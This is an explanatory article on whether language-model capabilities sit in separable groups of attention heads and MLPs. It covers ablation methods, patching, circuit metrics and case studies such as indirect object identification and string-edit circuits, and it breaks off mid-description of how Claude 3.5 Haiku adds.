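# Whether language model capabilities come from separate groups of attention heads and MLPs

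## Heads, MLPs, ablation, and what counts as a separate group

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The same network adds numbers, completes computer programs and answers questions about a passage. Nobody assigns parts of it to these tasks, because training adjusts all the weights together to improve the predictions. The trained model may still contain separate parts for separate capabilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks, test this by disabling part of the model and measuring which tasks it then does worse.

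Each attention head and each whole multilayer perceptron (MLP) block counts as one component. A group is any set of components, or of neurons inside MLP blocks, that someone claims serves one capability. A circuit is a small part of the model's computational graph (its components and the connections between them) that researchers think is responsible for the model's behaviour on one task.

### How a transformer computes

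Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer first converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the result is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The stream only carries what the components have added and does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and it turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

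A layer holds several attention heads and one MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In "The keys on the cabinet", a head can carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the last word, where the model must choose between "are" and "is". An attention layer is usually described as joining the outputs of all its heads and multiplying them by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as letting each head add its own output to the stream, so it makes sense to remove one head and keep the others.

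An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the stream's length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. A neuron's activation scales one fixed vector, and the block's output is the sum of these scaled vectors, so each neuron adds to the stream as each head does.

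Models have far more neurons than components (attention heads and MLP blocks). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models with 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Qwen3-4B has the most components, with 32 heads and one MLP block in each of its 36 layers. The choice of unit affects whether two tasks count as separate, because tasks that use different neurons in the same MLP block share a component but no neurons.

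### Why addition permits separation and does not guarantee it

If some heads wrote only to certain directions of the residual stream, and only components involved in arithmetic took input from those directions, deleting those heads would not affect reading comprehension. The architecture allows this. A head works with a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and never interact.

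The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it, though, so the neurons' signals have to overlap. With four neurons per stream dimension in every MLP block, the midpoint of a 50-layer model has 100 neurons per stream dimension in the layers before it and another 100 in the layers after it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads delete what earlier layers wrote. If so, the later component is useful only in combination with the earlier one.

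A more basic obstacle is that components respond nonlinearly to the sum. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, *u* + *v* − 1), where *u* and *v* are the contributions of two earlier heads. With *u* = *v* = 1 it outputs 1. Deleting either head lowers the output to 0, and so does deleting both, so the heads' effects don't add up even though their contributions to the stream do. Normalisation also makes effects non-additive. Before a component takes its input, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, so removing one large contribution rescales all the rest. The architecture therefore doesn't settle the question, and researchers have to intervene in a working model to answer it.

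### What zero, mean and counterfactual ablation remove

Ablation replaces a component's output during a run, and all later computation uses the replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) formalizes this as computing everything before component *i* as usual, then setting the output of *i* to a chosen value *a*, which determines what the model loses.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. This removes everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same on every input. Later layers were trained with that constant part present, and zero has no special meaning as an activation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn that zeroing can push a model's activations well outside their normal range. A fall in accuracy may then reflect general disruption more than the component's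 role in the task.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of inputs. The average keeps what those inputs have in common and removes what varies between them. If the inputs are all two-digit additions, the average keeps the information that the prompt is an addition but not which numbers are being added.

Counterfactual ablation, which many papers call resample ablation, replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input, usually one that differs from the original in a single respect. For "47 + 63 =", the replacement might be the value on "12 + 25 =", so the component supplies the wrong operands, whereas under mean ablation it would supply no particular operands. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from repeated resampling, which gives the average of the effects. The results differ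 when a unit is all-or-nothing. For example, if a neuron has activation 10 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, mean ablation inserts 5, a value the neuron never takes.

The choice of replacement also changes what counts as the capability. Replacing activations from one addition prompt with those from another reveals the components that handle the operands, but misses any that only detect an arithmetic prompt, because those behave alike on both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts finds the components that deal with the two leaders but misses any that encode only that the answer is a country. Miller and colleagues found that such choices can change results considerably, so an ablation score means little unless the ablation type is reported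 with it.

### From activation patching to attribution patching

Activation patching is systematic counterfactual ablation, usually of one component at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model's knowledge of where landmarks are.

1. Choose two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the components' outputs.
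3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with its saved Louvre value.
4. Measure how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every other component.

Patching an output in this way changes the input of every later component. A researcher can also patch a single edge, the connection from one component to another, so only the receiving component gets the changed value.

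The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Inserting values from a corrupted prompt (one altered so that the right answer changes) into a run on the clean prompt shows which values are necessary to keep the right answer. Inserting clean values into a corrupted run shows which values are sufficient to restore it, but a component that passes this test may still depend on others. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Restoring only the neuron's clean value brings back "Prize" because that value already includes the information the head copied, which the neuron could not have obtained without the head.

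One run per component is affordable for a thousand components. It becomes expensive for hundreds of thousands of neurons, or for edges, of which even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Let *x* be the clean input, *x′* the corrupted one, *a<sub>c</sub>* the activation of component *c*, and *L* a measure of success such as the log-probability of the right answer. The estimated effect of patching *c* is

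$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

that is, activation difference times gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which *L* changes when the activation moves slightly, and the product extrapolates that rate over the whole distance between the two activations. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all components at once.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, apply the method to single neurons and explain the product with subject-verb agreement. A neuron gets a large score only if its activation differs between "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" and if, in addition, the choice between "are" and "is" depends on that activation. Say the neuron has activation 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.4. The score is (0.5 − 2.0)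 × 0.4 = −0.6, a predicted loss of 0.6 in the log-probability of "are". (Han and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so that a helpful neuron scores positive.)

Attribution patching gives rough estimates. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with the true effects of patching edges and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates that tended to be about twice the true size. Attribution patching takes little compute, so it is useful for picking candidates, but an actual ablation still has to confirm them.

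The estimate also fails where *L* is flat at the clean input, because a gradient near zero gives a score near zero however much the component matters. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced a variant that uses integrated gradients. This variant averages the gradient over several points (five in the paper) on a straight line between the token vectors of the corrupted and clean inputs, then multiplies that average by the same activation difference.

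To turn scores into a group, researchers rank the units and keep the top share, for instance 10% of components or 0.1% of neurons.

### Measuring what a group does

Let acc<sub>T</sub>(*S*) be the model's accuracy on task *T* with the set *S* ablated. The intact model's accuracy is acc<sub>T</sub>(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, and the accuracy lost by ablating *S* is drop<sub>T</sub>(*S*) = acc<sub>T</sub>(∅) − acc<sub>T</sub>(*S*).

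A group has *necessity* for a task if performance falls when the group goes. Removing any tenth of a network does some damage, so the fall needs a comparison. Li and Subramani ablate a random control group *R* as well, which they draw from outside *S* and match to it in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity}_T(S) = \frac{\text{acc}_T(R) - \text{acc}_T(S)}{\text{acc}_T(\varnothing)}$$

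If a model scores 80% on a task, 72% without the random group and 30% without the group under study, necessity is (72 − 30)/80, or about 0.53. Without the control, we would attribute the full 50-point drop to the group under study, including the eight points that the model would lose if any group of that kind were removed.

*Faithfulness* reverses the experiment: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the performance remains. Hanna and colleagues normalise it as

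$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where *m* is the circuit's performance, *b* that of the whole model on clean inputs and *b′* that of the whole model on corrupted inputs. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 that it does no better than a model fed the wrong information throughout. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

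Faithfulness is the usual measure of sufficiency, but it measures sufficiency relative to a type of ablation. Under mean or counterfactual ablation, the components outside the circuit still supply whatever is constant across the task's prompts. Miller and colleagues count this as an advantage because it isolates the specific task from processing such as generic grammar. It is a limitation when the question is independence, because a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 under mean ablation may depend heavily on grammar processing that the ablation left in place.

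*Specificity* concerns other tasks. A task's group is specific if ablating it harms that task much more than it harms others. Li and Subramani summarise this for task *A* as a gap:

$$\text{gap}_A = \text{drop}_A(S_A) - \operatorname*{mean}_{B \neq A}\ \text{drop}_A(S_B)$$

The formula compares the effects of different groups on the same task. Comparing one group's effects on different tasks would make every group look specific to any task on which performance drops sharply after slight damage to the model. Li and Subramani also measure *consistency* within a task, which is the share of each single example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

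*Overlap* compares the membership of two groups and needs no ablation. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both groups divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two groups overlap somewhat by accident. If each is a random fraction *p* of the model, a given unit lies in both with probability *p*² and in at least one with probability 2*p* − *p*². The expected index is therefore close to

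$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

which is 5.3% when *p* is 10% and 0.05% when *p* is 0.1%. An overlap of 3% would be less than chance for groups of the larger size and sixty times chance for the smaller.

The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to be in a group. In a model with 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, two groups of 70 components might each contain all 28 blocks and 42 heads picked at random. On average, they would share the 28 blocks and 2.6 heads, an overlap of 28%, even though the heads were picked independently. Random baselines for both overlap and necessity therefore need the same mix of heads and blocks as the real groups.

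Overlap is also a poor substitute for an experiment. Hanna and colleagues found circuits that shared most of their components with a reference circuit but still differed in faithfulness. A missing link can break a circuit while barely changing which components it includes. The head and the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example don't overlap at all, yet one is useless without the other.

*Transfer* means that a group found on one dataset or task is also necessary or sufficient for another. Necessity is measured by drop<sub>B</sub>(*S<sub>A</sub>*), compared with the drop for a matched random group, and sufficiency by the faithfulness of *A*'s circuit on *B*'s prompts. Han and colleagues test necessity. They take the neurons found on a source task, run the model on a prompt from a different target task, and replace those neurons' activations with their values on an altered version of the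 target prompt. Whether transfer is desirable depends on the pair of datasets or tasks. A group said to serve addition should transfer between two sets of addition problems, but if it also transfers to reading comprehension, it isn't specific to addition.

### Additivity and the interaction term

Necessity, specificity and transfer all come from removing one group at a time. *Additivity* requires removing two together. For groups *A* and *B* and a given task, the interaction term is

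drop(*A* and *B* together) − drop(*A*) − drop(*B*)

If it is zero, the joint ablation costs what the separate ones cost in sum, as it should if neither group depends on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda's comparison of circuits with logic gates shows how it departs from zero. Where a result needs both inputs (an AND gate), losing one input is as bad as losing both. Where either input is enough (an OR gate), losing one costs nothing and losing both costs everything. With invented drops in percentage points:

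| Relation of the two groups | drop(*A*) | drop(*B*) | drop(together) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Task needs both (AND) | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 40 | +40 |

The last row is the easiest to misread because both groups look irrelevant when ablated one at a time. Models contain such arrangements, including self-repair, in which other components partly compensate for an ablated one. In neuroscience, *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* treats the same pattern, a deficit that only a particular combination of lesions produces, as a hallmark of brain functions that more than one structure can support.

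A negative interaction is harder to interpret, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. If a model scores 80% and each ablation lowers accuracy by 50 points, the joint drop is at most 80 points, so the interaction is at most −20. Suppose the two ablations spoil questions independently, each leaving three-eighths of the correct answers intact. Then accuracy after the joint ablation is about 11%, and the interaction is about −31 even though the groups do not depend on each other. Groups that share members also give a negative interaction automatically, since the joint ablation removes the shared members only once. The test works best on disjoint groups with moderate individual effects.

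### A worked example: math and reading

Imagine a model that answers 80% of math questions and 80% of reading questions correctly. Attribution patching has produced a group *M* from math prompts and a group *R* from reading prompts. Ablating each group in turn gives these drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Math | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate *M* | 40 | 4 |
| Ablate *R* | 5 | 36 |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, if one lesion impairs function 1 and spares function 2, and another lesion does the reverse, one can assume that the two brain areas are relatively independent in function. The standard example is damage to Broca's area, which impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs speech comprehension. In the invented model, the specificity gap is 40 − 5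 = 35 points for math and 36 − 4 = 32 points for reading.

Now suppose the experiment had come out differently:

| | Math | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate *M* | 40 | 38 |
| Ablate *R* | 34 | 36 |

Ablating each group hurts its own task exactly as much as before, so a study that tested only whether *M* matters for math and *R* for reading would get the same result in both cases. But the gaps have shrunk to 6 points for math and −2 for reading, which means that ablating *M*, the supposed math group, now hurts reading slightly more than ablating *R* does.

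The double dissociation in the first table rules out the possibility that both tasks rely on *M* and *R* to the same degree, but it does not show that *M* can do math without the rest of the model. Suppose the model also contains a third set of components that parses every prompt and passes the result to *M* and *R*. Ablating *M* then harms only math and ablating *R* harms only reading, as in the first table. But if we keep *M* and zero everything else, *M* receives no parsed prompt. Math accuracy falls to, say, 2%, for a faithfulness of 2/80, or 0.025, if the score on corrupted inputs is zero. The table could not have revealed this because none of its four numbers comes from an experiment that removed the third set.

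The table also doesn't show what happens when *M* and *R* are removed together. Math drops by 40 when only *M* is removed and by 5 when only *R* is removed. A joint drop of 45 would mean no interaction, while a joint drop of 70 would mean that *R* had been supporting math after the loss of *M*, even though math hardly needs *R* when *M* is present.

A double dissociation can arise without dedicated groups. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to map a word's spelling to its meaning. The network had feed-forward connections, which carry signals from input to output, and recurrent ones, which feed them back. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so they made more effective use of the recurrent connections. Cutting the feed-forward connections reduced performance more on abstract words, while cutting the recurrent ones reduced it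 more on concrete words. Standard reasoning would imply a module for each kind of word, but both kinds relied on the same connections to different degrees.

Double dissociations can also arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, a network with a single route and a single mechanism shows apparent double dissociations after damage. The paper explains them as the tails of a bell curve of the damaged network's performance. This objection is stronger against case studies of a few patients than against language models, where a researcher can ablate a hundred random groups and count how often a 35-point gap occurs by chance. But repeating the ablations does not answer the objection from Plaut's network. Chater concluded that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers need to weigh each case alongside other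 evidence.

### Localized, specific, independent

Statements that a model "has a math circuit" tend to run together three claims which need different experiments.

A capability is *localized* if some small group is more necessary for it than a matched random group of the same size. Both tables are compatible with this. If a capability instead depended a little on half the neurons in the model, no small group would meet this definition.

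The group is *specific* if removing it harms the capability and leaves others largely intact. The groups in the second table may well look localized, but they are not specific. Components that every task needs will produce this result, and they will rank near the top of the attribution scores for math because math, like every other task, fails without them.

The group operates *independently* if it performs the task with the rest of the model ablated and its contribution doesn't depend on the other group being present. In the model with the shared parser, the groups are specific to their tasks but fail the first condition. A group could also be independent of the rest of the model without being specific, if it handled both math and reading with no outside help. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from faithfulness, under an ablation severe enough to remove any help from the rest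 of the model, and from joint ablations. A specificity gap or low overlap is not a substitute for either.

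## Circuits reused across related tasks: names, colours and string edits

### The indirect object identification circuit

The first detailed circuits came from small models and narrow tasks. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, and it gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. Researchers still use the task as a test case, although the model is long obsolete. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose IOI partly because the answer is a single token and earlier work had mapped the circuit.

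Wang and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen connections. They started from the logits and worked backwards, looking at each stage for the heads that influenced those already found. They identified 26 heads in seven classes, which pass information along as follows.

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. *Induction heads* do the same job by another route. They rely on *previous token heads*, which have already copied information about the first "John" to the word after it.
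2. At the last word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this signal to the end of the sentence.
3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. The signal from the S-inhibition heads lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John", so most of it goes to "Mary".

The signal encodes both the name "John" and the position where it first occurred. When Wang and colleagues altered the two separately, changing the position had the larger effect. A mechanism that works by position doesn't have to involve names, so the model could plausibly reuse it on other tasks.

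The two remaining classes are *negative name mover heads*, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and *backup name mover heads*, which take over when the ordinary name movers are missing. Because of this self-repair, ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference between the two names by only 5%.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all heads outside the circuit, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But they left every MLP block running, and the model could not do the task at all when they ablated the blocks after the first layer, so the heads are not an independent group. The circuit also did not include everything that contributes to the task. When Wang and colleagues searched for heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model would make the two differ most, the gap reached 87% of the original logit difference. This was an early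 sign that one task can have alternative circuits.

### From names to colours

The IOI circuit explained one sentence pattern. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a model uses the same heads for other tasks. Their second task, Colored Objects, lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Each question follows a solved example. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, after confirming that it has the same kind of IOI circuit. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

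Both tasks require the model to select one of several words in the prompt and copy it. Path patching revealed similar stages in each. Duplicate token and induction heads detect a repetition, which is the second "John" in IOI and the second mention of the pencil in Colored Objects. Mover heads later copy a word to the output. Between these stages, inhibition heads in IOI steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads instead bring information about the object being asked about to the last position and steer the mover heads towards its colour. Blocking the attention of three content gatherers to the question cut accuracy to 35%, roughly chance, while blocking three random heads in the same layers left it at 49.9%.

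If each circuit includes the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain 32 different heads in total and share 25 of them. This is a Jaccard index of 78%, compared with about 4% for two random sets of the same sizes. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the Colored Objects circuit.

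The inhibition heads are also active on Colored Objects, but they don't help because they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours, as the IOI circuit would. This raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7% without introducing new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

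The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. The mover heads provide better evidence. The researchers did not intervene on them directly, yet their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads can evidently steer the mover heads for colours as they do for names, although they do not do so in the unmodified model.

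### Numerals, number words and months

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies three more closely related tasks: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. In GPT-2 small, four heads matter for all three. Removing any one of them from the circuit lowers the logit difference by 28% to 79%, depending on the head and the task. One of these heads detects neighbouring members of a sequence, another carries information about the most recent members to the end of the prompt, and a third attends to the last member and promotes its successor. An MLP block is mostly responsible for producing the next member.

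Lan and colleagues also ablated the heads of these circuits in a larger model, Llama-2-7B. The model then failed on 98–100% of two-digit additions, compared with 33% when they ablated random heads instead. The random ablations control for general damage, but the prompts in this comparison all involve numbers or ordered sequences. Without a comparison on another kind of task, such as grammar, the result could mean either that these tasks share heads for processing numbers or that the model needs the ablated heads for almost any completion.

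### Ten string edits

With only two or three tasks, it's hard to tell whether circuits resemble each other because the tasks do. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks that involve editing strings of symbols. They trained a 58-million-parameter model for the purpose. Unlike the GPT models, it has six encoder layers that process the input and six separate decoder layers that produce the output, using information they get from the encoder through cross-attention.

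| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| append | A B , C D | A B C D |
| prepend | A B , C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | A B , C D | C D |
| remove_second | A B , C D | A B |

The full model gets at least 94% right on the six operations that take one string, and between 83% and almost 100% on the four that take two.

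Instead of ranking units by attribution patching, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask for each task. Their units are the individual entries of the vectors that the attention and MLP modules output, about 15,000 in all. This is a finer unit than a head or an MLP block, and it also differs from an MLP neuron, which lies inside the block. Unit *i* gets a mask value

$$m_i = \sigma(\beta s_i)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is a number that training adjusts. The factor β grows during training until practically every mask value is 0 or 1. The model's own weights stay fixed. In place of its usual value *z<sub>i</sub>*, each unit passes on

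$$m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\,\tilde z_i$$

where *z̃<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's average over prompts for that task. A mask value of 1 thus leaves the unit alone, and 0 mean-ablates it. Training makes the masked model's output match the full model's while adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the mask values, for every unit that it keeps. As a check, Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to four small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered every working unit.

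The circuits contain between 13% (copy) and 39% (prepend) of the units. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations use more of the model, but λ also affects circuit size, and they used a value ten times smaller for the four two-string operations. In a separate test on repeat, reducing λ tenfold enlarged the circuit from 20% to 32% of the units. Some of the size difference between tasks is therefore probably due to λ.

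They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. For the one-string operations, accuracy in per cent was:

| Circuit | copy | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 99 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| echo | 83 | 93 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| repeat | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| swap | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| shift | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

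Each circuit does its own task well but can hardly do most of the others. The exception is copying, which the echo, repeat and swap circuits can also do. The copy circuit cannot do their tasks, as one would expect if those tasks involve copying and something more. The two-string operations show a similar asymmetry, with the remove_first circuit scoring 55% on remove_second and the remove_second circuit scoring 0% on remove_first.

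The circuits look more interchangeable when judged by faithfulness than by accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On swap prompts, the copy circuit scores 0.64 averaged over all output positions, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping require different symbols. The two operations differ only at the ends of the string, so a circuit that only copies still matches most of a correct swap.

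### Overlap without shared ability

Most pairs of string-edit circuits have a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlap more, with indices from 0.36 to 0.42. These figures are above chance. For example, the reverse and swap circuits have an index of 0.42, while two random circuits, each matching the original's share of units from every module, would have an index of about 0.15.

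Overlap between circuits is still a poor guide to what a circuit can do. The reverse circuit contains 57% of the copy circuit's units but scores 0% on copying, while the repeat circuit contains only 42% of them and scores 90%. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others, which overstates shares of 42% to 57%.

Changing the type of ablation can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. When Mondorf and colleagues searched again with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, the new copy circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.19 with the old one. The copy and reverse circuits found with mean ablation overlap more, with an index of 0.34. Under zero ablation, the repeat circuit's accuracy on copying fell from 90% to 1%, though its accuracy on repeating fell too, to 23%. Its ability to copy had depended on the average activations that mean ablation leaves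 in place.

### Combining two circuits

If two circuits worked independently, a model that kept both and ablated the rest should perform both tasks. Mondorf and colleagues tested this with unions of two circuits, which contain every unit in either circuit. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five unions. The last column shows the largest gain on a third task over the better of the two original circuits.

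| Union | First circuit's task | Second circuit's task | Largest gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | 86 → 69 | 96 → 10 | echo, 6 → 78 |
| swap + reverse | 94 → 60 | 96 → 45 | shift, 7 → 33 |
| swap + repeat | 94 → 84 | 86 → 0 | reverse, 27 → 56 |
| shift + echo | 95 → 56 | 93 → 46 | copy, 83 → 94 |
| reverse + echo | 96 → 80 | 93 → 6 | swap, 8 → 27 |

Every union lost accuracy on both of its original tasks, and three lost all or nearly all accuracy on one of them. The proportional loss was always greater on the second circuit's task. This may be because Mondorf and colleagues fixed each unit outside the union at its average over prompts for the *first* task. In the union of repeat and reverse, those averages contain whatever all repeat prompts have in common, which could include the instruction to repeat. The model would then process a reverse prompt using some activations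 from the wrong operation.

Whatever their cause, the failures are evidence against independence. The full model contains both circuits and does both tasks, so it must depend on activations outside the union of the two circuits to keep the operations separate.

The union of the repeat and reverse circuits echoes correctly 78% of the time, though neither circuit alone exceeds 6%. Such gains are not composition in the ordinary sense, since reversing A B C D and repeating the result gives D C B A D C B A, while the echo is A B C D D. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit's units shifts the activations towards a form that suits another task the model already knows. If so, the union partly restores the full model's ability to echo, and the model need not build an echo from a repetition and a reversal.

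### From shared heads to a shared algorithm

Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models may use a small number of general-purpose building blocks. The 78% overlap alone does not establish this, because two tasks follow the same algorithm only if the shared heads do the same job in both and pass information to one another in the same way.

Counting shared heads does not measure whether two circuits also share connections. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for several tasks and found that pairs often had a Jaccard index of only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges, far below the index for components. A model may also follow a similar procedure on two tasks with different heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task in larger versions of GPT-2. IOI and Colored Objects shared five of the ten in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of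 the XL heads from the IOI list act as mover or negative mover heads on both tasks. The top heads may differ because a larger model has more heads that can do each job.

Running one task's circuit on another task is a more direct test, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models? (2025)* points out that a circuit may score well on the other task because it leaves out units that work against the right answer there. GPT-2 Medium has such units, since patching its inhibition heads slightly improved its performance on Colored Objects. A circuit without those heads could therefore gain accuracy without sharing any more of the mechanism.

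The evidence for a shared algorithm in GPT-2 Medium is stronger than the 78% overlap alone would provide, because Merullo and colleagues also examined what the heads attend to and what happens downstream when their attention changes. But the evidence covers only one pair of tasks, and they picked Colored Objects because its strategy already looked similar to that of IOI, so the 78% cannot be taken as a typical degree of reuse.

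The shared heads may also be ones that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues looked at two comparison tasks. In Greater Than, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In World Capitals, it completes "The capital of France is". They report that Colored Objects shares 22% of the Greater Than circuit and 25% of the World Capitals circuit. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 78%, which counts only heads, because half or more of each comparison circuit consists of MLP blocks. Counting only heads, the Colored Objects circuit contains 4 of the 9 in the Greater Than circuit (44%), 4 of the 7 in the World Capitals circuit (57%) and 25 of the 29 in the IOI circuit (86%). The overlap with IOI is still larger, but 44% and 57% are high for tasks chosen as contrasts, since a random head would have about a 7% chance of being in the Colored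 Objects circuit.

The heads shared with Greater Than are mostly induction heads, and those shared with World Capitals are mover heads. These heads act at the beginning and end of the procedure that IOI and Colored Objects have in common. The two tasks use different heads in the middle, where the model uses the repetition to decide what to copy. Much of the overlap could therefore come from general mechanisms for matching and copying, rather than from an algorithm specific to choosing among alternatives.

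A better control would keep the prompt and the type of answer and change only the procedure. For example, it could list the same three coloured objects and then ask for the colour of a ripe banana. The model would still have to understand a question and output a colour, but copying from the list would not help. If the 25 shared heads select an item from a list, ablating them should reduce performance on IOI and Colored Objects much more than on the banana question, and more than ablating random heads from the same layers does. If performance falls equally on all three tasks, the heads do something more general. Li and Subramani later made this kind of comparison across unrelated tasks.

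In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using artificial prompts that varied how often two symbols occurred, and measured the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then ablated the same heads in a different task, where the model gets sixteen short reports and answers whether more of them support one state, such as "open", than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads matched by layer, so general damage cannot explain the difference. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the comparison with random heads cannot show whether the eight heads weigh evidence or only help to choose between those two words. Ablating them in a yes/no task with nothing to count would distinguish the two explanations.

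## One task, several mechanisms: addition and alternative circuits

Comparing the circuits for two tasks assumes that each task has a single circuit. Addition fits this assumption poorly, because even one correct sum can come from several computations running in parallel. Researchers who have found one circuit for a task and looked for another have usually found one.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

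In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36 + 59 =". They approximated its MLP blocks with a larger set of units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and drew a graph of the features that influence the answer. The computation splits into two paths.

1. Early features represent each operand both by its approximate size and by its last digit.
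2. One path combines the approximate sizes into an estimate of the sum, say about 92.
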